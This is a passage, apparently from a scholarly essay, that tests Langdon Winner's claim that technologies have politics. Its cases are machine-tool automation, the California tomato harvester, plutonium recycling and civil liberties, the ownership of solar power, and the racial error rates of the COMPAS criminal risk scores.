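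The historian David Noble made the choice between those two methods famous. In *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979), he argued against technological determinism. If engineers had two workable ways to automate the same tool, there was no single path, and one could ask why industry took the one it did.

Engineers at General Electric in Schenectady, New York, developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947, according to teaching notes on *Social Choice in Machine Design*. A machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded each movement, and the machine then repeated the movements to make copies, so only someone who could do the machinist's job could program it.

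With numerical control, a programmer works from a drawing of the part and writes a numerical list of positions for the cutting tool. The machine then moves the tool from one position to the next. To cut a curved edge, it makes short straight cuts between points so close together that the result passes for a curve. The programmer may never have cut metal and can work in an office away from the shop floor.

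Winner points out that the two systems have similar electronic and mechanical components, but Noble saw a political difference between them. Record-playback leaves the knowledge of how to make a part with the machinist, while numerical control lets managers move it to a planning department that answers to them.

The US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on numerical control from 1949 to 1959. According to the teaching notes, the engineers assumed that writing the programs would be trivial because they did not know how much of a machinist's work depends on unwritten skill. The military spent $62 million on development alone. The machines performed poorly and were too expensive for small firms. Noble thought industry persisted with them because managers wanted control of the shop floor and the Air Force did not have to worry about cost. His 1984 book on this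 history, *Forces of Production*, sharply divided its readers, according to a memorial essay from the Society for the History of Technology.

A simpler explanation is that numerical control could do more. A recording can repeat only what a machinist has already managed by hand, and the Air Force wanted aircraft parts with curved surfaces that were very hard to cut by hand. If a designer changes the part slightly, somebody using the recording method has to make and record a new first copy, whereas a programmer can edit some of the numbers. According to EBSCO, numerical control became the standard both because it could automate general-purpose machine tools and because it strengthened management.

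One way to separate the two is to ask whether shops with little interest in weakening their machinists also bought the machines. James Fallows, a journalist who had reviewed Noble's book, and B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, argued about this in the letters pages of the *New York Review of Books*. Kuttner agreed that aerospace firms had separated programming from cutting, but wrote that such firms owned fewer than 10 per cent of the numerical control machines in use. Most were in job shops, which make short runs of parts for other companies, and there he thought the effect was the reverse of deskilling, "from bee to architect". Fallows replied that he admired Noble's careful history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers.

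Kuttner was not neutral, but he had a good point. By the 1980s cheap microprocessors had made it practical for machinists to write programs at the machine itself, which they could not practically do with the equipment Noble studied in the aerospace plants. Who wrote the program therefore depended partly on the machine's design and partly on how a firm divided the work. In Winner's terms, numerical control was strongly compatible with management control but did not require it.

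Record-playback did not guarantee machinists' power either, because once a company has a recording, it needs the machinist only for new parts. Kurt Vonnegut worked in public relations at General Electric in Schenectady in the late 1940s, and in his novel *Player Piano* (1952), engineers record a master machinist's movements and use the recording to run the lathes without any machinists. Noble showed that industry had a real choice, but he did not show that workers would have been much more secure with record-playback.

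*Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, by Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, measures how the computerised successors of these machines affected jobs. It finds that the industries most exposed to them between 1970 and 2010 raised output per worker and cut production jobs. Workers in the affected areas moved from metalworking into other manufacturing, and some went back to school. Union members escaped the job losses. The study did not examine who wrote the programs, so Noble's claim about control remains untested. Still, if workers could be protected by union membership, which McCormick's moulders lost, then the machines' effect depended on the bargain between workers and employers as well as on the machines' design.

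### The tomato harvester

The tomato harvester cuts the plants at the ground, shakes the fruit loose and carries it up to be sorted. It replaced crews who went through each field three or four times, picking only the ripe tomatoes by hand. The seed specialist Jack Hanna and the engineer Coby Lorenzen began work on it in 1949 at the University of California's campus in Davis (de la Peña, 2013). Hanna bred a tomato to suit the machine. It was tough, ripened all at once and came away from the stem easily, but according to Winner it was also less tasty.

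In Winner's account, the tomato harvester saved growers about five to seven dollars a ton. It cost more than $50,000, so it made sense only on a large farm. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the tonnage rose substantially. By the late 1970s mechanisation had directly eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

The word "directly" is the weak point, because growers adopted the machine just as the government took their workers away. Under agreements that began in 1942, Mexican labourers known as braceros came to work on American farms, usually on contracts of six weeks to six months. At its height the programme supplied almost half a million workers a year. President Kennedy's administration held that braceros depressed the wages and employment of American farm workers, and President Johnson's administration ended the programme on 31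 December 1964. *Destalking the Wily Tomato* (Friedland and Barton, 1975), the first full study of the harvester's social consequences, treated the end of the programme as the trigger for the switch to the machine.

Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether American farm workers gained from the bracero exclusion. They compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had used few or none, and found no detectable effect on wages or employment. In a 2017 draft of the paper, they calculated that wages in a typical heavily dependent state should have risen by about 12 per cent if farmers had kept producing as before. But farmers changed their methods, and tomatoes are the clearest example. Mechanical harvesters had been on sale since the late 1950s and roughly doubled what each worker could harvest, yet few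 growers had bought one. After the braceros left, Californian growers switched almost at once. Growers in Ohio, which the exclusion had not affected, did not. For most of the bracero crops that had no comparable machine, production fell and stayed down.

Growers in California bought 75 tomato harvesters in 1964 and 250 in 1965, according to Huffman (2012), in *The Status of Labor-saving Mechanization in U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Harvesting*, and within about five years machines picked 95 per cent of the crop. Huffman says that the expected end of the bracero programme prompted the research. That may explain the urgency around 1960, but Hanna and Lorenzen had started about fifteen years before the programme ended.

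Growers had not wanted to lose their cheap labour, and the harvester was a second-best replacement for it. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, compared 16 crops and found that after 1964 inventors took out many more harvesting patents for the crops that had depended most on foreign workers. Even with the new machines, the value of farms fell in the counties that had relied most on braceros.

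Winner's figure of 32,000 jobs lost by the late 1970s is probably a figure for 1972. The same number appears in The Nation's *The Farm Workers' Next Battle*, which gives some 50,000 harvest workers in 1964 and 18,000 in 1972. Growers then planted more tomatoes, and by 1976 the workforce was back up to 27,000, which makes the loss nearer 23,000. But 1964 was also the last year of the braceros, so many of those 50,000 were men whom the government was about to shut out, with or without a machine. Without the harvester, growers would have had to pay more to attract American pickers, or grow less. The machine did eliminate jobs, but nobody can find the number by subtracting one year's workforce from another's.

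The number of growers is uncertain too. In a 1980 study, the agricultural economists Alain de Janvry, Phillip LeVeen and David Runsten counted 1,072 Californian tomato growers in 1964 and 845 in 1975. If their count and Winner's are both right, most of the growers who disappeared did so before the harvester spread. The study does support his larger point about concentration, since the average grower had 132 acres of tomatoes in 1964 and 354 in 1975.

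Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, put the gross return to society on research spending for the tomato harvester at about 1,000 per cent. They calculated that the return would still have been highly favourable if the pickers had been compensated for the wages they lost. The pickers received no compensation and had no union to demand it, so those who lost wages were worse off even though society as a whole gained. Schmitz and Seckler called for policies that would spread the gains and costs of new technology more fairly.

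In *Economic Impacts on Consumers, Growers, and Processors Resulting from Mechanical Tomato Harvesting* (1987), Kim, Schaible and colleagues estimated how the gains from the machine between 1960 and 1977 were divided. Consumers gained the most, between $297 million and $733 million, depending on how much labour would have cost without the machine. Growers as a group gained between $70 million and $197 million, and so did the canning companies. Friedland and Barton explained in *Tomato technology* (1976) that canners such as Del Monte and Hunt bought nearly all the processing tomatoes in bulk. With so few buyers, growers usually had to accept the price that the leading canner set, so part of what they saved in the field went to the canners. Kim and colleagues deliberately left displaced workers out of their calculations.

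Winner says he knows of nobody who has alleged a plot, and that Friedland and Barton cleared Hanna and Lorenzen of any wish to concentrate the industry. He uses the harvester as his main case of bias in the research process itself. Public agricultural colleges, he says, had tended for decades to help big farms. This is harder to prove than a plot, for which a critic can look for evidence such as an order from Moses to an engineer. A critic of the university has to show that its research, taken as a whole, favoured one kind of farm over many years and could reasonably have been different.

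Some evidence suggests that the harvester, at least, could have taken a different form. Huffman describes a smaller harvester, towed by a tractor, that the Pik Rite company developed in the 1980s for farms in the Midwest and East. In 2012 it cost about $150,000 to $160,000, against roughly $450,000 for the self-propelled Californian model. Harvesting with it cost about $48 a ton, compared with $28 in California, so a small grower using it would still have been at a disadvantage. But a cheaper machine spreads ownership more widely, even if it costs more per ton to use, and no one in California chose to develop one during the years when growers were leaving.

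Winner also treats the electronic sorter as a separate choice. The early harvesters carried about twelve people who picked out green fruit and clods of dirt by hand. In the 1970s engineers added sensors that detected each tomato's colour and air jets that rejected the bad ones. By Huffman's figures, harvesting a ton took 5.3 hours of labour by hand, 2.9 with the early machines and eventually 0.4. The harvester spread because pickers were scarce, but scarcity is a much weaker explanation for the sorter, which eliminated most of the jobs on the harvester.

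### Who could have objected

McCormick's intent was the clearest of the three, but its machines were the worst. The tomato harvester had the largest effects, though nobody had meant it to hurt anyone. A citizen can learn more from the available alternatives than from intent. McCormick had moulders who made better castings for less, so savings, at least, cannot justify the purchase. Buyers of machine tools could have chosen record-playback, though it could not do everything numerical control could. Californian growers had a workable alternative to the harvester only as long as the braceros came. After 1964 the real choice was how large and expensive the harvester would be and how many people would work on it.

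The moulders could probably have answered Winner's question about who would lose power. But a private owner was buying equipment for his own foundry, and they could object only through the union he was trying to break.

Machinists faced a different difficulty. In the mid-1950s, according to Hamilton's (1997) doctoral thesis on the history of industrial control, Americans and others argued loudly about automation. Alarmists predicted a massive loss of skill, and optimists predicted an age of prosperity. Meanwhile, a small group of engineers and Air Force officials was deciding what form automation would take in the machine shop. The public argument came early enough to influence that decision, but it was about automation in general. A machinist who wanted record-playback would have had to know that it existed and that someone was deciding against it.

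The braceros were in the weakest position of all, because they were foreigners on short contracts who could not vote in the country where they worked. Winner addresses his questions to citizens, and most of the people who had picked the tomatoes were not citizens.

But the harvester came out of a public university, so in principle the public had a say. By the 1970s the United Farm Workers union had taken the matter to the state legislature. According to Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land*, a union spokesman, Michael Linfield, asked for a moratorium on research that displaced workers until someone had studied its social effects and the state had arranged compensation. James Kendrick, the university's vice-president for agriculture, admitted that none of its 1,500 agricultural scientists was studying those effects. The union was about ten years too late for the tomato harvester,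 but a lettuce harvester was still in development. Friedland, a sociologist at the Santa Cruz campus, wanted to study its social effects, but the university would not fund the work. He called the university's attitude "social sleepwalking", almost exactly the image Winner later used.

In 1979 the California Agrarian Action Project, which supported small farmers, and a number of farm workers sued the university. They argued that its research on mechanisation used public money to help large agricultural businesses, and their leading example was the harvester. The Los Angeles Times' *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research* reports their claims that the harvester had put 18,000 farm workers out of jobs and driven 3,500 growers out of business. The university called the suit a politically motivated attack on academic freedom. Over eight years the plaintiffs dropped, or the courts dismissed,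 every claim but one. The dropped or dismissed claims included an allegation that some of the university's regents had held interests in firms that profited from the research. The paper's editorial *Setback for Research* noted that suspicions of conflicts of interest and a bias towards big farms had never been proved.

The surviving claim rested on the Hatch Act of 1887, a federal law that pays for agricultural research in the states. In 1987 Judge Raymond Marsh ruled that the act obliged the university to give small farmers "primary consideration". He ordered the university to produce a plan within 90 days and to set up a process for considering everyone the law was meant to benefit. William Hoerger, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, said small farmers needed help with management, finance and marketing, and had little use for expensive techniques. This was close to the scrutiny Winner had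 asked for in his book the year before. The scrutiny would have applied only to projects with Hatch money, and federal funds of all kinds made up 3 per cent of the research station's budget.

The case ended in 1989, when three judges of the California Court of Appeal reversed Marsh's ruling in *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California*. They found that the Hatch Act never mentions the small family farmer and that the US Department of Agriculture had approved the university's review procedures. Those procedures covered scientific merit, and the university did not claim to have any process for assessing how its research affected particular groups. The judges also noted that the trial court had never found that Hatch money paid for research that injured small farmers or anyone else. "The judiciary is not the forum to debate national farm policy," they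 wrote. They pointed out that Congress had passed separate laws to support research for small farms and had asked for a yearly report on how new farm technology might affect family farms. Congress had not required universities to assess those effects before building a machine.

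## Nuclear and solar power

The foundry, the machine shop and the tomato field could each have used other machinery, or the same machinery on other terms. Winner also makes the stronger claim that some technologies require or strongly suit a certain pattern of authority, however engineers design them. Opponents of nuclear power often argued this way in the 1970s. Winner quotes the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who wrote that safe reliance on nuclear power as the main source of energy "may be possible only in a totalitarian state". Hayes thought scattered solar power was more compatible with equality, freedom and cultural variety. Both technologies have since spread far enough to test these claims.

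### What a system requires

Hayes says that nuclear power may require a particular social arrangement, but claims only compatibility for solar power. These claims need different evidence. One good example of people running a technology well without a certain arrangement is enough to refute the claim that the technology requires it. A claim of strong compatibility allows exceptions, so testing it means comparing many cases. Hayes's claims are also about society at large, so evidence about how people run a power station is not enough to settle them.

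Engels's cotton mill is an example of what a system requires internally. The cotton passes from room to room, so everyone has to keep the steam engine's hours, whoever owns the mill. But in *On Authority*, Engels also explained how the workers themselves would decide the rules. They would first agree on the hours. A delegate in charge of each branch of the work would then settle questions as they came up, or the workers would settle them by majority vote where possible. Winner leaves this out and writes only that workers must subordinate their wills to the people in charge. Engels called even a majority vote authoritarian, because outvoted workers still have to obey and he defined authority as imposing one person's will on another, a definition that would also make a town council authoritarian.

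Engels thought a railway needed a dominant will to settle all minor questions, though he accepted that a committee carrying out the majority's decisions could provide it. He insisted on a single commander only for a ship in danger, where everyone's life depends on instant obedience. Some anarchists answered that workers would be entrusting their delegates with a commission, not giving them authority. Engels mocked them for thinking that renaming a thing changed it. They had a better point than he acknowledged, because workers who choose their own delegate have a power that a mill owner's employees lack.

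In the same essay, Engels also wrote that all socialists expected political authority to disappear after the revolution, while the steam engine would continue to set the hours of work. He saw no contradiction in having a strictly ordered mill in a society without a state.

Alfred Chandler's claim that railroads needed a hierarchy of managers also concerns a system's internal organization. In *The Visible Hand*, which Winner quotes, Chandler argued that small family firms, until then the usual form of business, could rarely manage trains, track and repair shops spread over a large area. He accepted that a country's culture and politics affected how it met these needs, but gave little sign that a railroad could be run very differently.

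The failure of family firms rules out one alternative, but it does not show who should appoint the managers or whom they should answer to. In the twentieth century many governments took over their railways and kept the hierarchy, but the managers answered to ministers instead of shareholders. Chandler and Engels were probably right that a large system with many interdependent parts needs common rules and people to coordinate the work. That does not settle who makes the rules, which is most of what Winner means by politics.

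Americans had long believed that authority inside a company had little effect on politics outside it. Winner doubted this, and cited a study that found American business leaders impatient with the principle of one man, one vote. The executives asked how well democracy could work for a government if it did not work for a firm. Winner admitted that the findings were far from conclusive. Executives may have brought these opinions to the job, and ordinary employees may draw the opposite lesson from taking orders all day.

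### The atom bomb

The atom bomb is Winner's clearest case because it can kill so many people that its owners must keep its control completely predictable. Nobody suggests that a missile crew should vote on whether to launch, as the workers in Engels's mill could vote on their hours. A railway can recover from a local manager's bad decision, but nobody can undo a nuclear explosion. Redesigning the bomb would not help, because it has to be dangerous to work as a weapon. The political system makes little difference either, since the United States, the Soviet Union, China and France all kept their bombs under tight central command.

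Although the bomb requires a small, disciplined group with secure communications, the number of people who must consent to its use is still a political choice. In the United States the president alone can order its use, but a country could require several officials to agree without making its weapons easier to steal or to fire by accident.

Winner says that democracies have to stop the habits of managing the bomb from spreading into politics as a whole. He does not say that owning the bomb turns a country into a dictatorship. The American record suggests that these habits spread to some extent. Harold Relyea, in a 1981 symposium in the *N.Y.U. Review of Law and Social Change*, traced American atomic secrecy to the wartime weapons programme and examined what the rules on atomic information meant for democracy and people's rights. By the 1970s, people who needed access to restricted atomic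 data for their work had to undergo an investigation of their character, associations and loyalty.

Such measures also had causes other than the bomb. John Shattuck, writing in the same symposium, treated nuclear power as one part of a larger "national security state". He cited, among other cases, *Korematsu v. United States*, the 1944 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld the order excluding Japanese Americans from the West Coast. This was before the first atom bomb exploded. Governments restrict rights when they feel threatened, with or without nuclear technology, so anyone making the comparison has to ask how much the technology adds.

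### Ayres's argument about plutonium

Winner's main evidence about nuclear power comes from Russell Ayres's *Policing Plutonium* (1975), an article in a Harvard law journal about a proposal to use plutonium as reactor fuel. Reactors that run on uranium produce plutonium, a metal that can fuel other reactors or make a bomb. At the time, American power companies left the plutonium mixed with the other waste in their used fuel, which was so radioactive that a thief would have needed massive lead containers to move it. The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that then oversaw nuclear power, was considering letting companies separate the plutonium (reprocessing) and use it as new fuel (recycling).

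Separated plutonium is much easier to steal because people can handle it without heavy shielding. Under the plan, it would travel from storage to fuel factories and then to reactors, where it would be kept until needed. Ayres thought that the techniques for building a crude bomb were already public and that only a lack of plutonium was stopping private groups from making one. Such a bomb might explode with the force of a thousand tons of TNT. Thieves could also spread plutonium in the air, where a small amount could kill many people.

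Ayres then worked out what a government would have to do to prevent theft. It could keep accounts of the material, but the Commission accepted an error of 0.5 per cent. A careful employee could take a little at a time, stay within that margin, and eventually have enough for a bomb. Employers would therefore want to know whom they could trust. In 1974 Congress had given the Commission power to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people who handled plutonium. At the Kerr-McGee fuel plant in Oklahoma, managers were already making workers take lie-detector tests. They asked whether workers belonged to the union, had talked to newspaper reporters or had slept with a colleague, and they moved those who refused the test to menial jobs.

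The government would also have to watch people outside the industry. A report to the Commission had recommended infiltrating groups that might try to steal nuclear material. Ayres found that the Supreme Court allowed almost unlimited use of informers, and that judges rarely refused wiretap requests. They refused none of the 816 requests in 1971 and five of the 860 in 1972.

The worst measures would come after a theft of plutonium. Instruments could not detect well-wrapped plutonium at a distance, so the police would have to search a whole city building by building. The army might impose curfews, hold civilians and try them in military courts. Ayres did not think judges would stop any of this while a city was in danger. He feared that a "nuclear priesthood" would eventually replace the ordinary institutions of law enforcement.

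In Ayres's view, citizens could still weigh civil liberties against cheaper fuel before recycling began, but afterwards the danger would be real and every new restriction would seem reasonable. He therefore argued that federal environmental law already required the Commission to study the effects on civil liberties before it approved the plan, and that if the law did not, Congress should. His argument is very close to Winner's proposal that citizens examine the implied contract in advance, and it included a legal procedure for doing so. The magazine *Environmental Action* had raised a similar concern in December 1974 in *Plutonium recycle or civil liberties?*, subtitled "We can't have both".

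Winner uses Ayres's article to support a broader claim than Ayres made, that people who think design changes can fix the social effects of nuclear power are "dead wrong". Ayres wrote that the safeguards at ordinary nuclear plants had posed no serious threat to civil liberties in two decades. *Findings on Plutonium*, a collection of extracts from the Canadian anti-nuclear group CCNR, includes an expert finding that theft would become a threat only with recycling or with reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium. Ayres also mentioned safer ways to recycle, such as mixing the plutonium with highly radioactive material so that thieves could not handle it, or putting the different plants together on one site in "nuclear parks". He thought these would cost more but threaten civil liberties less. If he was right, recycling is at least partly a flexible technology.

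### What happened to the plutonium

Americans never faced the terms Ayres had warned about, mostly for reasons unrelated to his warning. President Ford put commercial reprocessing on hold in 1976, and President Carter deferred it indefinitely in 1977, mainly because they worried that other countries would use civilian plutonium to make weapons. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but by then reprocessing looked like a poor investment and no company took it up.

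Some of what Ayres feared appeared in America anyway. Diamond (1981), a reporter at *Newsday*, listed the protections that federal rules required at nuclear sites, including barriers, surveillance, alarms and, when necessary, deadly force. *The Setting*, an introductory piece in the same symposium, went further, stating that surveillance and infiltration were already in use against nuclear "terrorists", broadly defined. *Nukes and Civil Liberties*, in the radical Detroit newspaper *Fifth Estate*, reported preliminary evidence that the FBI and CIA might be monitoring community groups concerned about nuclear power. That evidence is weak, since it came from an unfinished study by activists. Even solid evidence would not show that nuclear power was the cause, because the FBI had already spied on civil rights and anti-war groups in the 1960s.

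Other countries did reprocess. France separates plutonium at La Hague, on the Normandy coast, and has used it in ordinary power reactors since 1987. Lorries carry the plutonium most of the length of the country to the fuel factory. Britain separated plutonium at Sellafield until 2022. West Germany and Japan sent used fuel to both countries and later burned some of the recovered plutonium in their own reactors.

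None of these countries has declared martial law over plutonium or searched a city for it, and there is no public record of anyone stealing enough of it from a civilian plant to make a bomb. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, and the French still regularly vote out their governments. Hayes's claim that reliance on nuclear power might be possible only under totalitarianism is wrong.

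Ayres's milder predictions were more accurate. In 1976 Britain passed a law that let the Atomic Energy Authority's police carry guns and pursue thieves beyond its sites. In 2003, after Greenpeace activists had stopped a lorry carrying plutonium in a French town, the French government classified information about such shipments as a defence secret, so voters who live along the route are not entitled to know when the plutonium passes.

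The closest match to Ayres's prediction came in West Germany a few months later. Klaus Traube was a manager at the company building a fast-breeder reactor, a type designed to produce plutonium, at Kalkar on the Rhine. The domestic intelligence service suspected him of contact with terrorists, and around the beginning of 1976 its agents broke into his house and hid a microphone there. Traube had done nothing wrong, but he had already lost his job. Ayres had predicted covert surveillance of employees on much the same grounds.

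The public reaction was less like his forecast. When the magazine *Der Spiegel* revealed the bugging in 1977, it caused a national scandal, and the interior minister, Werner Maihofer, resigned the following year, partly because of it. Winner had expected that people who would not accept the hard requirements of such a technology would be "dismissed as dreamers and fools".

The plutonium industry operates much as Winner and Ayres predicted, with vetted staff, armed police and secret transport, and no country that recycles plutonium has managed without these measures. It is much less clear that recycling has changed life outside the industry. The United States does not recycle plutonium, but it also vets nuclear workers and arms the guards at its plants, so the additional loss of liberty from recycling seems to have been modest.

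Ayres's harshest predictions were about what a government would do after a theft. They remain untested because no theft on that scale has come to light in fifty years, a record that makes one seem less likely than Ayres feared. *The Civil Liberties Implications of a Nuclear Emergency*, another paper in the law review, argues that extreme measures could outlast the emergency. Officials would treat them as a precedent, courts might uphold them, and a frightened public might demand more.

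### The solar forecast

Solar electricity was Winner's own example of a contract still open to choice. In the early 1980s solar cells were too expensive for ordinary use, and he described three forms the technology might take if they became cheap:

- large central plants that feed the existing grid, as a coal plant does
- medium-sized groups of panels, perhaps one for each neighbourhood
- separate systems on the roofs of homes, schools and factories

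Winner wanted people to ask how large the systems should be, who should own them and how they should be managed. He also wanted them to ask whether the equipment should run automatically or whether the people who made and used the power should help match use to supply. He leaned towards more dispersed forms, which would give responsibility to more people. He did not ask for exorbitant sacrifices to achieve this, but he thought people should not automatically choose the cheapest power.

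Winner predicted that solar power would arrive with the same "institutional and physical centralization" as other modern technologies, because government researchers were looking only for the most efficient kind of solar electricity and large oil companies were buying up the small firms in the field.

Winner disagreed with enthusiasts who thought renewable energy was democratic by nature. He wrote that the results would depend on the hardware and on the institutions people built around it, and that it might still be possible to "turn this silk purse into a sow's ear". His prediction of centralisation was based on who would make the choices, since the solar cell itself did not require it.

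The cells did become cheap. According to SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market Outlook 2026-2030* (2026), solar power now supplies about 9 per cent of the world's electricity. IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026), a report by the International Energy Agency's solar research programme, estimates that the world installed 698 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025. Large central plants made up 410 gigawatts, or 59 per cent. Distributed systems, which are mostly on or near the buildings that use the power, made up 286 gigawatts.

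The total includes about 90 gigawatts that official statistics do not record, mainly an adjustment for how China measures its large plants. Without them, the central share falls only to about 57 per cent. Distributed systems grew by 23 per cent in 2025, faster than central plants, which grew by 11 per cent. Winner was right that central plants would lead, but distributed systems hold around two-fifths of a very large market, which is more than his forecast would suggest.

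Distributed solar includes large commercial systems as well as panels on family homes. SolarPower Europe counts anything under 10 kilowatts as residential, but its commercial and industrial classes go up to 1,000 kilowatts, enough panels to cover a large warehouse roof. The owner of a warehouse chain may have more panels than a whole suburb.

Countries have made very different choices about how to use the same solar panels. Saudi Arabia added 6.8 gigawatts in 2025, almost all in large plants, while Pakistan added an estimated 16 gigawatts, almost all distributed. Spain built about nine times as much in large plants as in small systems. Distributed systems made up the larger share in Australia, Brazil, Japan and South Africa.

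A country's choice between large and small solar plants does not follow its form of government. Spain is a democracy and mostly builds large plants, while Pakistan, where the army has long had great political influence, mostly builds small ones. IEA PVPS attributes the growth of small systems in countries such as Pakistan to cheap imported panels and rising electricity prices. It links their dominance in Belgium, Switzerland and the Netherlands to a shortage of land. These cases count against Hayes's belief that dispersed solar power goes with an equal and free society, but they are too few to rule out a weak link.

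### Who owns the panels, and who controls them

The location of solar panels does not determine the answers to Winner's other questions, such as who owns them. A company can own the panels on a family's roof and sell the family the electricity or lease it the equipment. This arrangement, called third-party ownership, is common in the United States and seems to be growing. According to PV Tech's *Third-party ownership leads C&I, community solar financing in US* (2025), third parties had 72 per cent of the market for non-residential projects in 2024, up from 69 per cent in 2023.

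Tax law has shifted home solar in the United States towards company ownership. A federal tax credit for homeowners who bought their own panels ended on 31 December 2025, but company-owned systems could still qualify for a separate credit. Wood Mackenzie's *US distributed solar installers, developers and equipment suppliers navigate unprecedented change* describes a rush to finish customer-owned systems before the deadline. pv magazine's *Aurora Solar releases 2026 solar snapshot report* (2026) covers a survey in which 65 per cent of installers expected third-party ownership to account for most of their sales in 2026. *Solar Market Insight Report Q2 2026* (2026), from the American industry association SEIA, also forecasts that company-owned systems will drive growth when the home market recovers in 2027. A change in tax law can therefore determine who owns the panels even when the technology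 stays the same.

The equipment also comes from a few companies. Wood Mackenzie found that in 2025 Enphase, SolarEdge and Tesla supplied almost 93 per cent of the inverters for American homes. An inverter turns the current from the panels into the kind that a house can use. Winner had expected big companies to dominate solar power, and in this respect they do, but they are not the oil companies he was worried about. The largest owners of solar plants are not necessarily private either. Wood Mackenzie's *Global solar PV asset ownership report 2025* (2025) ranked the biggest owners at the end of 2024 and found that CHN Energy had displaced SPIC, both of which are Chinese state companies.

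Neighbourhood solar also exists, but it has turned out rather differently from what Winner seems to have imagined. In American "community solar", customers subscribe to a share of a solar array somewhere else and get a lower or steadier electricity bill. *The State(s) of Distributed Solar*, from ILSR, a group that campaigns for local ownership, reports such projects in twelve states and Washington, D.C. The large developers include Standard Solar, owned by the energy company Brookfield Renewable. Subscribers may save money without having any say in how the array is run, so in Winner's terms its politics are much like those of any other utility, even though it is medium-sized.

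Even families who own their panels may not fully control them. When the sun is strong and demand is low, solar systems can produce more power than the grid can take, so grid operators need a way to turn them down. IEA PVPS reports that China now requires distributed systems to be "monitorable, measurable, adjustable and controllable", and that other countries are moving the same way. Engels would have recognised the reasoning, because the parts of a grid depend on one another as the rooms of a mill do. But the grid needs only coordination, and its users could agree to that in different ways. A household could accept a limit in return for a lower bill or set its own battery to charge at noon, or the operator could switch off the household's panels.

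Winner's forecast was therefore partly right about size and, at least in the United States, more right about ownership. The larger problem is his belief that a society mostly loses its freedom to choose once it has made its first commitments. Four decades after he wrote, countries are still changing the form of their solar power, sometimes very quickly. PV Tech's *EU solar growth to slide in 2025* reports that the home rooftop market had fallen by more than 60 per cent since 2023 in most of a group of countries that included Italy, the Netherlands and Hungary, largely because governments had withdrawn their incentives. IEA PVPS reports that large plants then took the lead in the European Union in 2025.

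Solar power may be unusual in how little it commits a society to one form, because engineers can add it one panel at a time, and putting panels on roofs does not prevent anyone from building a solar plant in a field. A nuclear reactor is a single commitment that lasts for decades, and the plutonium in its spent fuel remains dangerous for far longer than any government has lasted.

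## Criminal risk scores and the choice of which errors to equalise

Software can be hard for the public to challenge, even though it looks far easier to revise than a bridge, which must be rebuilt to be raised, or a nuclear reactor, which commits a country for decades. A programmer can change one number in an afternoon, so software ought to be the clearest example of what Winner called a flexible technology. But people can argue about the number only if they know it is there, and American officials had been scoring criminal defendants by computer for years before the public learned how the errors were distributed.

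A criminal risk score estimates how likely a person is to commit another offence or miss a court date. The program that calculates it is an automated decision system, meaning software that makes or strongly shapes a decision about a person. The best-known American example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe, a company now called equivant.

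### What goes into a COMPAS score

In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, the article that made COMPAS famous. It reports that Northpointe builds its scores from 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and officials take the answers to the rest from criminal records. The company told ProPublica that the formula includes education and employment, but it kept the calculations secret. Race is not one of the questions, but several of the answers correlate with race in the United States, and a person's arrest record depends on where the police look as well as on what the person does.

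The software places each defendant on scales from 1 to 10, with separate scores for reoffending, violence and failure to appear in court. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The scores are ranks, not probabilities. A 10 puts a person in the riskiest tenth of a comparison group, which somebody has to choose. In a draft report, *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, Wisconsin's corrections department used 17,593 assessments from community supervision and 3,546 from prisons to consider whether to keep Northpointe's general group or use one based on Wisconsin's own offenders. Changing the group could move a man from medium to high even if his answers stayed the same.

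Broward County, Florida, uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In Wisconsin, officials have attached them to the report that a judge reads before sentencing, which goes beyond the product's intended use. equivant (2017) describes the core version as a tool for placing offenders and supervising them in the community. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the developer said he had not designed it for sentencing. In *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and the legal scholar Martha Minow (2022) count this sort of change in use among the reasons people distrust such software. They mention tools meant to identify detainees who will need extra support after release, which officials then use to decide whether to release them at all.

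Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum described the problem twenty years before the argument over COMPAS. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), they called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They traced such bias to attitudes and institutions that predate the system, to technical constraints and design decisions, or to a later mismatch between the system and the people or purposes it serves. COMPAS could be biased in all of these ways. But a system can treat two groups differently without treating either unfairly, so anyone who calls COMPAS biased has to say what fair treatment would have been.

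### What ProPublica found in Broward County

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters used Florida's strong open-records laws to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 whom it had assessed before trial and searched public records up to April 2016 for new charges. They calculated error rates from 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. They did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing a hearing as reoffending. They treated medium and high scores (5 or more) as predictions of reoffending, because Northpointe's own guide says that these scores get more attention from supervision agencies.

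They then compared two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score had flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it had missed.

COMPAS flagged 45 per cent of Black defendants who did not reoffend (805 of 1,795), compared with 23 per cent of white defendants who did not (349 of 1,488). It failed to flag 28 per cent of Black defendants who did reoffend and 48 per cent of white defendants who did. Its overall accuracy was similar for the two groups, at 64 per cent for Black defendants and 67 per cent for white defendants, but its errors more often overstated the risk posed by Black defendants and understated the risk posed by white defendants.

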